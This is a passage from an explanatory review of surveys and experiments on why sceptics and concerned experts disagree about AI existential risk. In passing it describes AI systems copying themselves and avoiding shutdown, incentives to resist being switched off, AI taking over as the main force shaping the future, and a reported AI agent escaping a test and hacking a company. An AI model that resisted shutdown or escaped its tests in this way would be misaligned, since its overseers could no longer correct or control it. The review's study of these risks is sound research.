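They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

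The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

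After eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' influence doesn't explain all of that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the way politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

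When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group gave a recognisable version of the other's beliefs, so their disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding.

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly. Humanity had to die out, or collapse so badly that for a million years the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. A future in which billions of people lived under the permanent rule of machines would not have counted, although most writers on AI risk would call it an existential catastrophe. But the definition was broad in one respect, since it included humans using AI to kill everybody.

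Neither of these oddities accounts for the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The groups were furthest apart on the kinds of extinction that misaligned AI might cause. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, against the sceptics' 0.02%, a ratio of 600 to one. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%, or about 17 to one.

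| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI has at least one of several very bad effects in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

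### The same machines, a different risk

The first row of the table is surprising because the sceptics were very slightly more confident that "powerful AI" would be developed than the people who feared it. The study defined this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is a high bar, though it falls short of superintelligence.

Dividing each group's risk by its chance of powerful AI gives a rough conditional risk:

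- Sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = about 0.13%
- Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 = about 23%

On these figures, the concerned group thought powerful AI was about 170 times as dangerous as the sceptics did. If the sceptics had adopted the concerned group's 88% and changed nothing else, their estimate of overall risk would have fallen slightly.

This division is only an illustration, because the sceptic with the median risk may not have had the median view of capability. The sceptics' final forecasts also ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, so the median doesn't represent all of them. The division assumes that AI can't cause a catastrophe without first becoming powerful in this sense. It also ignores when powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects it in 2095 might think it extremely dangerous and still give a low risk by 2100, because only five years would be left for anything to go wrong.

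Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for some conditional forecasts directly, so these don't have to be calculated by division. For one, they asked about the risk if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, which would probably take extraordinary AI. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.5% and the concerned group's was 26%. The sceptics' forecast was about five times what it would be without the growth, so capability did matter to them, but it was still only about a fiftieth of the concerned group's.

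The growth question also shows that a condition about capability can change forecasters' assumptions about alignment. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four saw no net effect. Those who saw lower risk reasoned that if humanity had built AI capable of this and survived, it had probably learned to control the AI. To isolate capability, a forecaster would have to imagine a world with better AI that was otherwise just like ours, but most participants seem to have imagined whatever world would be likely to produce better AI.

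On some nearer-term questions, the sceptics expected at least as much progress as the concerned group. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, by the study's definition, while the concerned group gave 10%. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Both groups had forecast that this would hardly change their estimates of the risk. The sceptics put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group put it at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't.

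The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. If so, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%. But sceptics gave this only a 1% chance, so most of the expected convergence came from the concerned group lowering its estimates slightly if 2030 passed without such a finding. For the pair in the middle of the rankings, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

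People may be bad at this kind of forecasting. On a question about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent about an hour. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because governments had started talking about AI policy.

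### Where to draw the line

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked when, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

The two groups agreed about whether AI would exceed humans at nearly every kind of paid thinking this century, but their forecasts of when it would be in charge differed by 405 years. Sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. A few important tasks might continue to need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Machines might be brilliant at thinking but poor at handling physical objects, which they would need to do to seize control of the planet. AI might run short of useful training data. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned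 group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because it was too expensive or because society decided against it.

Capability explains none of the gap in risk if it means human-level performance in 95% of domains, but it could explain most of the gap if it means AI that dominates the world. The second result depends on how likely participants thought dominant AI was by 2100, which they did not say. Suppose the concerned group would have said 80%, and that AI could cause an existential catastrophe only after becoming dominant. Their 20% risk of catastrophe would then imply a 25% risk from dominant AI (20% ÷ 0.80).

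| Sceptics' chance of dominant AI by 2100 (assumed) | Their implied risk if it arrives | Compared with the concerned group's 25% |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1% | 12% | About half |
| 5% | 2.4% | About a tenth |
| 20% | 0.6% | About a fortieth |

In the first row, the sceptics fear dominant AI almost as much as the concerned group does, but don't think anyone alive today will see it. In the last row, the two groups disagree mainly about how dangerous it would be. A median date of 2450 seems to fit the middle row best, where the groups disagree about as much over whether dominant AI will arrive this century as over what it would do.

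Even that may overstate the role of capability, because the question about dominance also depends on whether people keep control of AI. Someone who thinks they will, however capable AI becomes, has to give a late date for AI taking over as the main force in the world, and that date follows from their low estimate of the danger. Some sceptics did expect AI to remain a tool, or to stay under the control of human institutions or other AI systems. The sceptics' dates for superintelligence itself would be more useful, but Rosenberg and colleagues list them among the questions they still want answered.

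The thousand-year question suggests that timing matters a lot. It covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how satisfied people are with their lives. Over the next millennium, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would bring about at least one of these, not far below the concerned group's 40%. But the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100 (35%) and very little after 2200 (1%), while the sceptics gave 7.6% to the years before 2100 and 20% to the years after 2200. (The medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

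The sceptics' 30% includes misuse of AI by people and outcomes in which humanity survives but is miserable, so it doesn't show that they believe in AI catastrophe and merely expect it later. Still, 30% is a high probability for sceptics to give to a terrible outcome from AI. One sceptic told the researchers, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. Both largely accepted the concerned group's practical conclusion, though they rejected its estimate of the danger.

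### Long chains of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues think four disagreements contributed most to the gap between the groups: how long AI would take to far exceed humans in everything relevant, how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every living human, and how well society would respond to danger. The first disagreement and part of the third are about capability, the second is about goals, and the fourth is about institutions.

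On goals, one sceptic pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned group replied with versions of the instrumental convergence argument.

The researchers saw two general worldviews behind disagreements like this one. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future usually turn out wrong. They cited earlier alarms, such as the fear that computers would fail in 2000. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species that has existed for hundreds of thousands of years would be wiped out within a human lifetime, while the concerned group thought it was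 that humanity would survive alongside something much smarter.

A concerned participant, whom the study calls Teshi, noticed that the two sides were multiplying different things. Sceptics listed the events that would all have to happen for humanity to die out. If there are four and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.8% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are three and each has a 90% chance, the risk is 27% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Neither set of numbers looks unreasonable. The results differ because sceptics treat survival as the default outcome and concerned participants treat extinction as the default, and evidence about AI's abilities doesn't settle which is right.

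The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study disagreed about what to make of this. One, a superforecaster who wasn't in the study, argued that if smart, careful people spend weeks on a long argument and come away unconvinced, the argument probably isn't very good. Others answered that these people were chosen for the study because they were already unconvinced, and that they had earned their reputations on political questions with answers due within months. Another suggestion was that the concerned group had to rely on theory because they expected a break with the past, whereas people who expect the future to resemble the past can use it as evidence.

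That last suggestion seems right, and it weakens the idea that the two groups have different general styles of thinking. Showing that they do would require checking whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments about other subjects, such as economics or nuclear war. Rosenberg and colleagues propose this kind of research but haven't done it. They based their account of the two worldviews on what participants wrote and said about AI, so the worldviews aren't fully independent evidence of why participants said it.

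If the worldviews are real, though, they could help explain why beliefs about AI capability and beliefs about risk go together. Someone who thinks big changes take generations will doubt both that AI will soon run the world and that it could destroy humanity before anyone stopped it, and neither doubt has to come from the other. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient to disaster, which would lower their estimates of risk at any level of capability.

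Forecasters may rely on people they trust as much as on arguments. Of the questions to be settled by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would come to see a much higher risk. For the concerned group, it was whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If those researchers did, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change their forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants mostly treated a change of mind by people they respect as a sign of strong new evidence. This is reasonable, but it also means that someone can get both the belief in superintelligence and the belief in catastrophic misalignment from the same people, and that those who trust different people can disagree for years without anyone making a logical error.

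### The panel of 2026

The 2023 study is small and old, and its organisers picked people from the two ends of the debate, so it can't show how closely the beliefs go together among forecasters in general. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better for that. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public.

In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panellists about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered for two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (FRI, 2026) reports the median expert's answers.

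| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts thought faster progress would make AI about five times as dangerous over the century. Each expert judged both futures, so the increase can't be due to different sorts of people holding different beliefs. This is the clearest evidence that people who know the field think greater capability makes catastrophe more likely, as the sound-inference explanation predicts.

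The connection is weaker in absolute terms. In the probability formula, rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, so an expert who became ten points more confident of rapid progress should raise her overall risk estimate by less than one point. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI soon equals the best humans, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at only 10%. An expert can therefore be sure of rapid progress and still think catastrophe unlikely.

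The figures don't quite measure the link between superintelligence and misalignment. A terrorist who used AI to design a plague could cause the catastrophe in the question, and so could an army whose automated weapons worked as intended, but neither case requires misaligned AI. The death of a tenth of humanity is also much less than extinction, and AI that matches the best humans in 2030 is less capable than a superintelligence, which would greatly exceed them.

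The two futures also specify AI capability only for 2030. Panellists could make their own assumptions about later years, so someone picturing the slow future might still expect superintelligence in 2060. The 2% therefore includes some risk from very powerful AI that arrives late. If capability were fixed through 2100, the estimates in the two columns would probably differ more. The experts were partly comparing fast progress with slow progress, and their explanations fit that reading. Both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt.

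### Superforecasters and the arrival of AGI

It is harder now than in the 2022 tournament to argue that superforecasters were relaxed about extinction because they didn't believe in advanced AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of AGI from the eighth round of the panel, held in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

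The superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. They had become more impressed with AI since mid-2025, and had raised their expectations of its effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

Almost 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. In the ninth round, superforecasters also gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave 62%, and the public, though the least optimistic about AI's effects, gave 35%. Superforecasters seem to expect powerful AI, serious accidents and a good result overall. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but they don't fit easily into either the optimist or the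 doomer camp.

Another reason not to treat high expectations of AI as fear is that FRI's question about 2040 used the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society, for better or worse. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching the top level by then, alongside the rise of human beings, and a 24% chance of reaching the level below, alongside agriculture.

### Assuming that progress speeds up

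Studies can also hold fixed the pace of AI improvement rather than the level of capability. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and FRI asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI took over AI research and sped it up.

They measured progress by "effective compute", which multiplies computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times faster if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%.

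Most of that difference disappeared when the forecasters assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts then said 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. So the groups had disagreed about how soon AI would be able to do research, but not much about how that would affect the speed of progress.

Superforecasters and experts did disagree about the consequences for the rest of the world. METR and FRI asked both groups about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year and disasters on the scale of Covid-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions, which didn't close the gap. For example, if forecasts of 0.4% and 20% both double, the gap between them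 grows from 19.6 to 39.2 percentage points.

There were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so another sample could easily produce different medians. The written explanations are more useful. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and those who pictured AGI still expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. Some of the remaining gap therefore came from the two groups assuming different levels of capability under the same condition.

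## Experiments on changing people's minds about AI risk

In Field's survey, 15% of the experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. As with instrumental convergence, either learning about the idea made people worry or worried people were more likely to learn about it.

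Shared exposure can explain why the two beliefs go together only if it strengthens both and affects some people more than others. If everyone read the same book and became equally more confident of both, the beliefs would be no more strongly linked than before. Researchers can test whether exposure strengthens both beliefs by randomly assigning what people read, so that those who were already worried can't choose the worrying text.

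### Four readings for AI experts

Field did this with his experts. They rated his nine statements before and after reading an excerpt that took less than five minutes. Software chose one of four texts for each person at random:

- "Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell summarises the fear that AI will have the wrong goals
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's warning about technology, which is mostly about technologies other than AI
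- "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future of AI
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which served as the baseline because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk

Two of the nine statements are roughly about capability: that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and that existing methods can produce it. Two others are about risk. After the reading, the experts agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them, but neither shift was statistically significant. Field charts the shifts without giving their sizes, and he also reports no significant change on other statements.

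Field takes this as a sign that experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the software divided them evenly. Comparing two groups of 22 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations, or about one point on Field's scale. That is the distance from "neutral" to "agree", a large shift to expect from five minutes of reading. Comparing each person's first and second answers makes smaller shifts easier to detect, but the study would still probably have missed a shift of a quarter of a point.

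Russell's text is mainly about goals and Aschenbrenner's is largely about how fast AI is advancing, so a larger version of this experiment might have shown whether the two kinds of text affect different beliefs. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. One participant complained that the reading extrapolated from trends as Kurzweil does. A reader who stops believing a text at that point has no reason to accept its later claims about danger.

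### An evening at Harvard

A longer event had a clearer effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then talked with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

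About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people gave the same answer both times. Of the others, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

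| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if arguments change minds mainly on first hearing. (The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people.) But if hearing the arguments makes people more afraid, those who had already heard a great deal should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Instead, there was no significant correlation between familiarity and estimated risk before the event. This is probably because newcomers who choose to spend an evening at a talk with that title are already more worried than most newcomers. The audience's median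 estimate was near 50% at the start, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

After the event, the correlation between knowledge and worry was −0.25, so people who knew less now tended to worry more. In Field's survey, by contrast, more familiar respondents tended to be more concerned. The sign of this correlation evidently depends on who is asked and when, so it is poor evidence of what causes what.

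The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise could come from attendees giving the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the poll was anonymous. Attendees also reported their prior familiarity only at the end, when someone impressed by the talk might have decided that they had known very little before.

The bigger problem for studying the link between the two beliefs is that the survey had no question about capability, so we can't tell whether the talk changed how likely attendees thought superintelligence was or how likely they thought it was to cause catastrophe. Suppose an attendee arrived thinking that superintelligence was 70% likely and, if built, 70% likely to cause catastrophe. Ignoring other routes to disaster, her overall estimate would be 49%. If the talk raised either number to 80%, her estimate would rise by 7 points to 56%, which is close to the average change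 in the room.

### Interviews in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, had asked about capability and danger separately four years earlier. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to leading machine learning conferences. Gates described recent progress, including GPT-3, and asked whether AI would ever have the general abilities needed to replace all human jobs. Gates then used the example of an AI chief executive to ask about two arguments, each ending with the claim that "this is dangerous." The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

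| Step | Accepted it at some point | Share of those who responded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Such AI will exist eventually | 73 | 76% |
| It won't do exactly what its designers intended, which is dangerous | 55 | 58% |
| It will have an incentive to avoid shutdown, which is dangerous | 55 | 60% |

These counts overstate agreement, since they include anyone who agreed at any point. At least 18 people called the argument about designers' intentions valid at one point in the conversation and invalid at another.

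The researchers who rejected that argument often said that ordinary AI development would solve the problem, or that companies would test systems and fix them before release. Some said that humans have alignment problems too, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. The most common replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design an AI's objective that way and that people or other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen people thought misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment. Most of these are objections to Claim C, and a person could make any of them while expecting AGI within ten years.

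People who said that AGI would never happen were less likely to accept either argument. Most people who accepted the arguments expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected the arguments. This is partly because more people expected AGI (about three quarters) than accepted the argument about designers' intentions (58%), so some asymmetry would have appeared even if the beliefs had been unrelated.

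Of the 55 people who accepted that argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. They can't have learned the argument under that name from the AI safety community, though they might have met it under another name or in science fiction. People who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument. This counts against the idea that researchers believe in misalignment only because they spend time with people who talk about it.

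The conversations seem to have changed some minds, including about capability. Thirty people said at some point that AGI wouldn't happen, and nine of them also gave a date for it. In four cases that the analysts checked, the person gave the date after saying AGI wouldn't happen. About five months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. Respondents weren't asked which way their beliefs had changed.

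Gates's invitations didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced the number of people who took part because they were already worried. But few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards "friendly" people. Friendly people may also be more likely to tell an interviewer that an argument is valid.

### Headlines and short arguments

Studies of the public have had many more participants but used shorter messages. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked Americans how likely very advanced AI would be to cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power if humanity developed it. Because the question assumes that such AI is developed, a change in the answer should reflect a change of mind about its danger. In the main poll, each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again.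 About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same.

One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates of the risk, but people rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The poll was informal, and some answers made little sense, but it suggests that the p(doom) people report a minute after reading something is partly noise.

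Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's "capability" to cause existential harm by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That is about a quarter of the smallest shift Field could have detected reliably, so his null result is compatible with an effect of this size.

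The word "capability" is misleading here, because the question asked how likely AI was to cause the harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that the question may mix likelihood with impact. After reading the headlines, someone could give a higher rating because AI now seemed more powerful, more hostile or easier for criminals to misuse.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults in which they varied only the forecast of AI's capabilities. They told some participants that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the others no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants hardly changed their views about when jobs would disappear. Only the group given 2060 became significantly more worried about losing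 jobs, perhaps because that date was easier to believe. The study didn't ask about catastrophe. It may also be hard to test in this way whether expecting powerful AI makes people afraid, because people's reactions to a forecast they don't believe don't show what they would fear if they believed it.

Messages about extinction may also appeal to an unusual minority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while those about jobs and children had the most. The researchers work in advocacy and communications, and they measured willingness to act rather than belief. But they suggest that people in AI safety are unusual in being able to stay engaged when they hear about mortal danger. If so, exposure and selection work together, as many people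 hear the argument and the few who respond to it form the community.

### An experiment that would separate the two beliefs

Outside experiments, people usually hear about AI's abilities and its misbehaviour at the same time. A story about an AI agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a company, for example, is evidence of both. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post from the Existential Risk Observatory, tentatively attributes a recent rise in awareness to both faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems.

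Nobody appears to have published an experiment that presents evidence of AI capability and arguments about misalignment separately and measures belief in both superintelligence and catastrophic misalignment. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment that used a similar method on another topic. An AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, and the researchers varied one feature of the conversation at a time. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference, and neither did warning people that it would try to persuade them. Telling the AI not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments made it much less persuasive.

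A comparable study of AI beliefs would need four groups. The first would read about what AI can do, with no mention of danger. The second would read why a powerful AI might have bad goals, with no claim that such an AI is coming. The third would read both texts, and the fourth would read a neutral text of the same length. Everyone would then estimate the chance of superintelligence by a fixed date, and the chance of a misalignment catastrophe if it arrives by then and if it doesn't. The invented results below assume that each text changes only the belief it is about. They leave out catastrophes that happen without superintelligence.

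| Text | Chance of superintelligence | Conditional risk | p(doom) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Capability evidence | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Misalignment argument | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Both | 60% | 20% | 12% |

One text alone raises p(doom) by two points and the other by four, but together they raise it by eight. A researcher who measured only p(doom) might think that each text had made the other more convincing, but the extra two points come from multiplying probabilities.

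It would be more interesting if a text changed the belief it wasn't about. If evidence of capability raised readers' estimates of the conditional risk, they would be inferring danger from power, as the sound-inference explanation predicts. If the misalignment argument made people more confident that superintelligence was coming, that would be harder to justify, because what a machine would do if it existed is not evidence that anyone will build it. It would suggest that people accept or reject the two ideas together. The researchers should also check whether the beliefs become more correlated among people who read both texts. Readers who trust the writer might believe both texts and other readers neither, which would link the beliefs even if each text, read alone, changed only the belief it was about.

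With equal groups, a study would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either text, and about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting an equally large interaction between the texts. Recruiting 3,100 people is easy with an online panel of the public but much harder with experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 87 got past the reading. At that rate, the larger study would need nearly 40,000 invitations.

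## Researchers' stated reasons, and those who hold only one of the beliefs

Two researchers can be equally unworried about AI for different reasons. One may think that AI capable enough to be dangerous is too far off to worry about, while the other expects it soon but thinks it will do what people want. News of a much more capable AI should worry only the first. A survey that asks only for a probability doesn't reveal this difference, but many researchers have also explained their reasons at length in interviews and essays.

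### Reasons given on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about the technology's risks. The podcast consists of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and technology executives, and the study covers almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Three language models worked through the transcripts in four steps:

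1. Two models separately summarised each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI. The third compared the summaries and wrote a final version.
2. The models split each summary into conclusions and the premises that supported them. They also filled in premises that the guest hadn't stated but that the argument needed.
3. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.
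4. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different guest. Where nobody could consistently hold both, they looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root disagreement if settling some other clash wouldn't remove it.

The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing pessimistic conclusions with optimistic ones gave 9,182 combinations, and the models classified 82% of these as contradictions. The table compares the root disagreements with those expected if guests were equally likely to disagree about any premise.

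| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Guests disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected, and about current facts only half as often as expected. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mainly about how AI will develop and behave, and much less about what would be good or bad. The eight-week collaboration between sceptics and concerned forecasters suggested the same.

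Disagreements over forecasts and over claims about cause and effect don't correspond neatly to disagreements about S and C, respectively. One disputed forecast, for example, was whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, which concerns both capability and control. The percentages therefore don't show which of the two beliefs the guests disagree about.

The arguments are more informative. The models grouped them by mechanism, meaning the steps by which one thing is supposed to lead to another, and the researchers then sorted the mechanisms by the question each one addressed.

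| Question | Optimistic arguments |
|---|---:|
| How quickly could AI become decisively powerful? | 21 |
| Can people engineer its motives and keep control? | 29 |
| Is the real danger human misuse? | 12 |
| Would advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it? | 20 |
| Is it too early for precautions? | 19 |

Only about a fifth of the optimistic arguments are mainly about how fast or how far AI will advance. Ten guests each made the most common of these, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. On this view, progress has been narrow and gradual, and general intelligence may need breakthroughs beyond deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. A guest could make this argument while rejecting superintelligence altogether, or while still expecting it in 2100.

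Five guests gave six arguments based on another mechanism, which counts against the risk but not against superintelligence. They argued that humans want to dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, but people design AI, so it needn't have any drive to survive or rule. If that is right, it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a chatbot. Believers in instrumental convergence would answer that a machine can resist being switched off without any evolved drive. Six more arguments are that superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other threats, so they depend on it arriving.

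The count of ten arguments to six is a poor measure of how opinion divides, because Fridman picks his guests and the counts cover eight years. A guest who saw no path to superintelligence in 2018 counts as much as one who saw none in 2026. All 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they provide less evidence than 9,182 independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error and still find an excess of disagreements about cause and effect of 11.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 16.9).

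The machine coding is a bigger worry. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with machine-written summaries, not with the interviews, and they had already reviewed an earlier version of the output for the same 30 summaries. They also didn't check the later steps, in which the models labelled which premises clashed and why. Across all topics, about three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that a model had supplied. Even a perfect record of what guests said might leave out what had really persuaded them.

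Individual researchers' own statements avoid the coding problem, but the people discussed below are famous partly for disagreeing with each other. Their statements can therefore show that some serious researchers hold a particular combination of beliefs, but not how common that combination is.

### Yann LeCun

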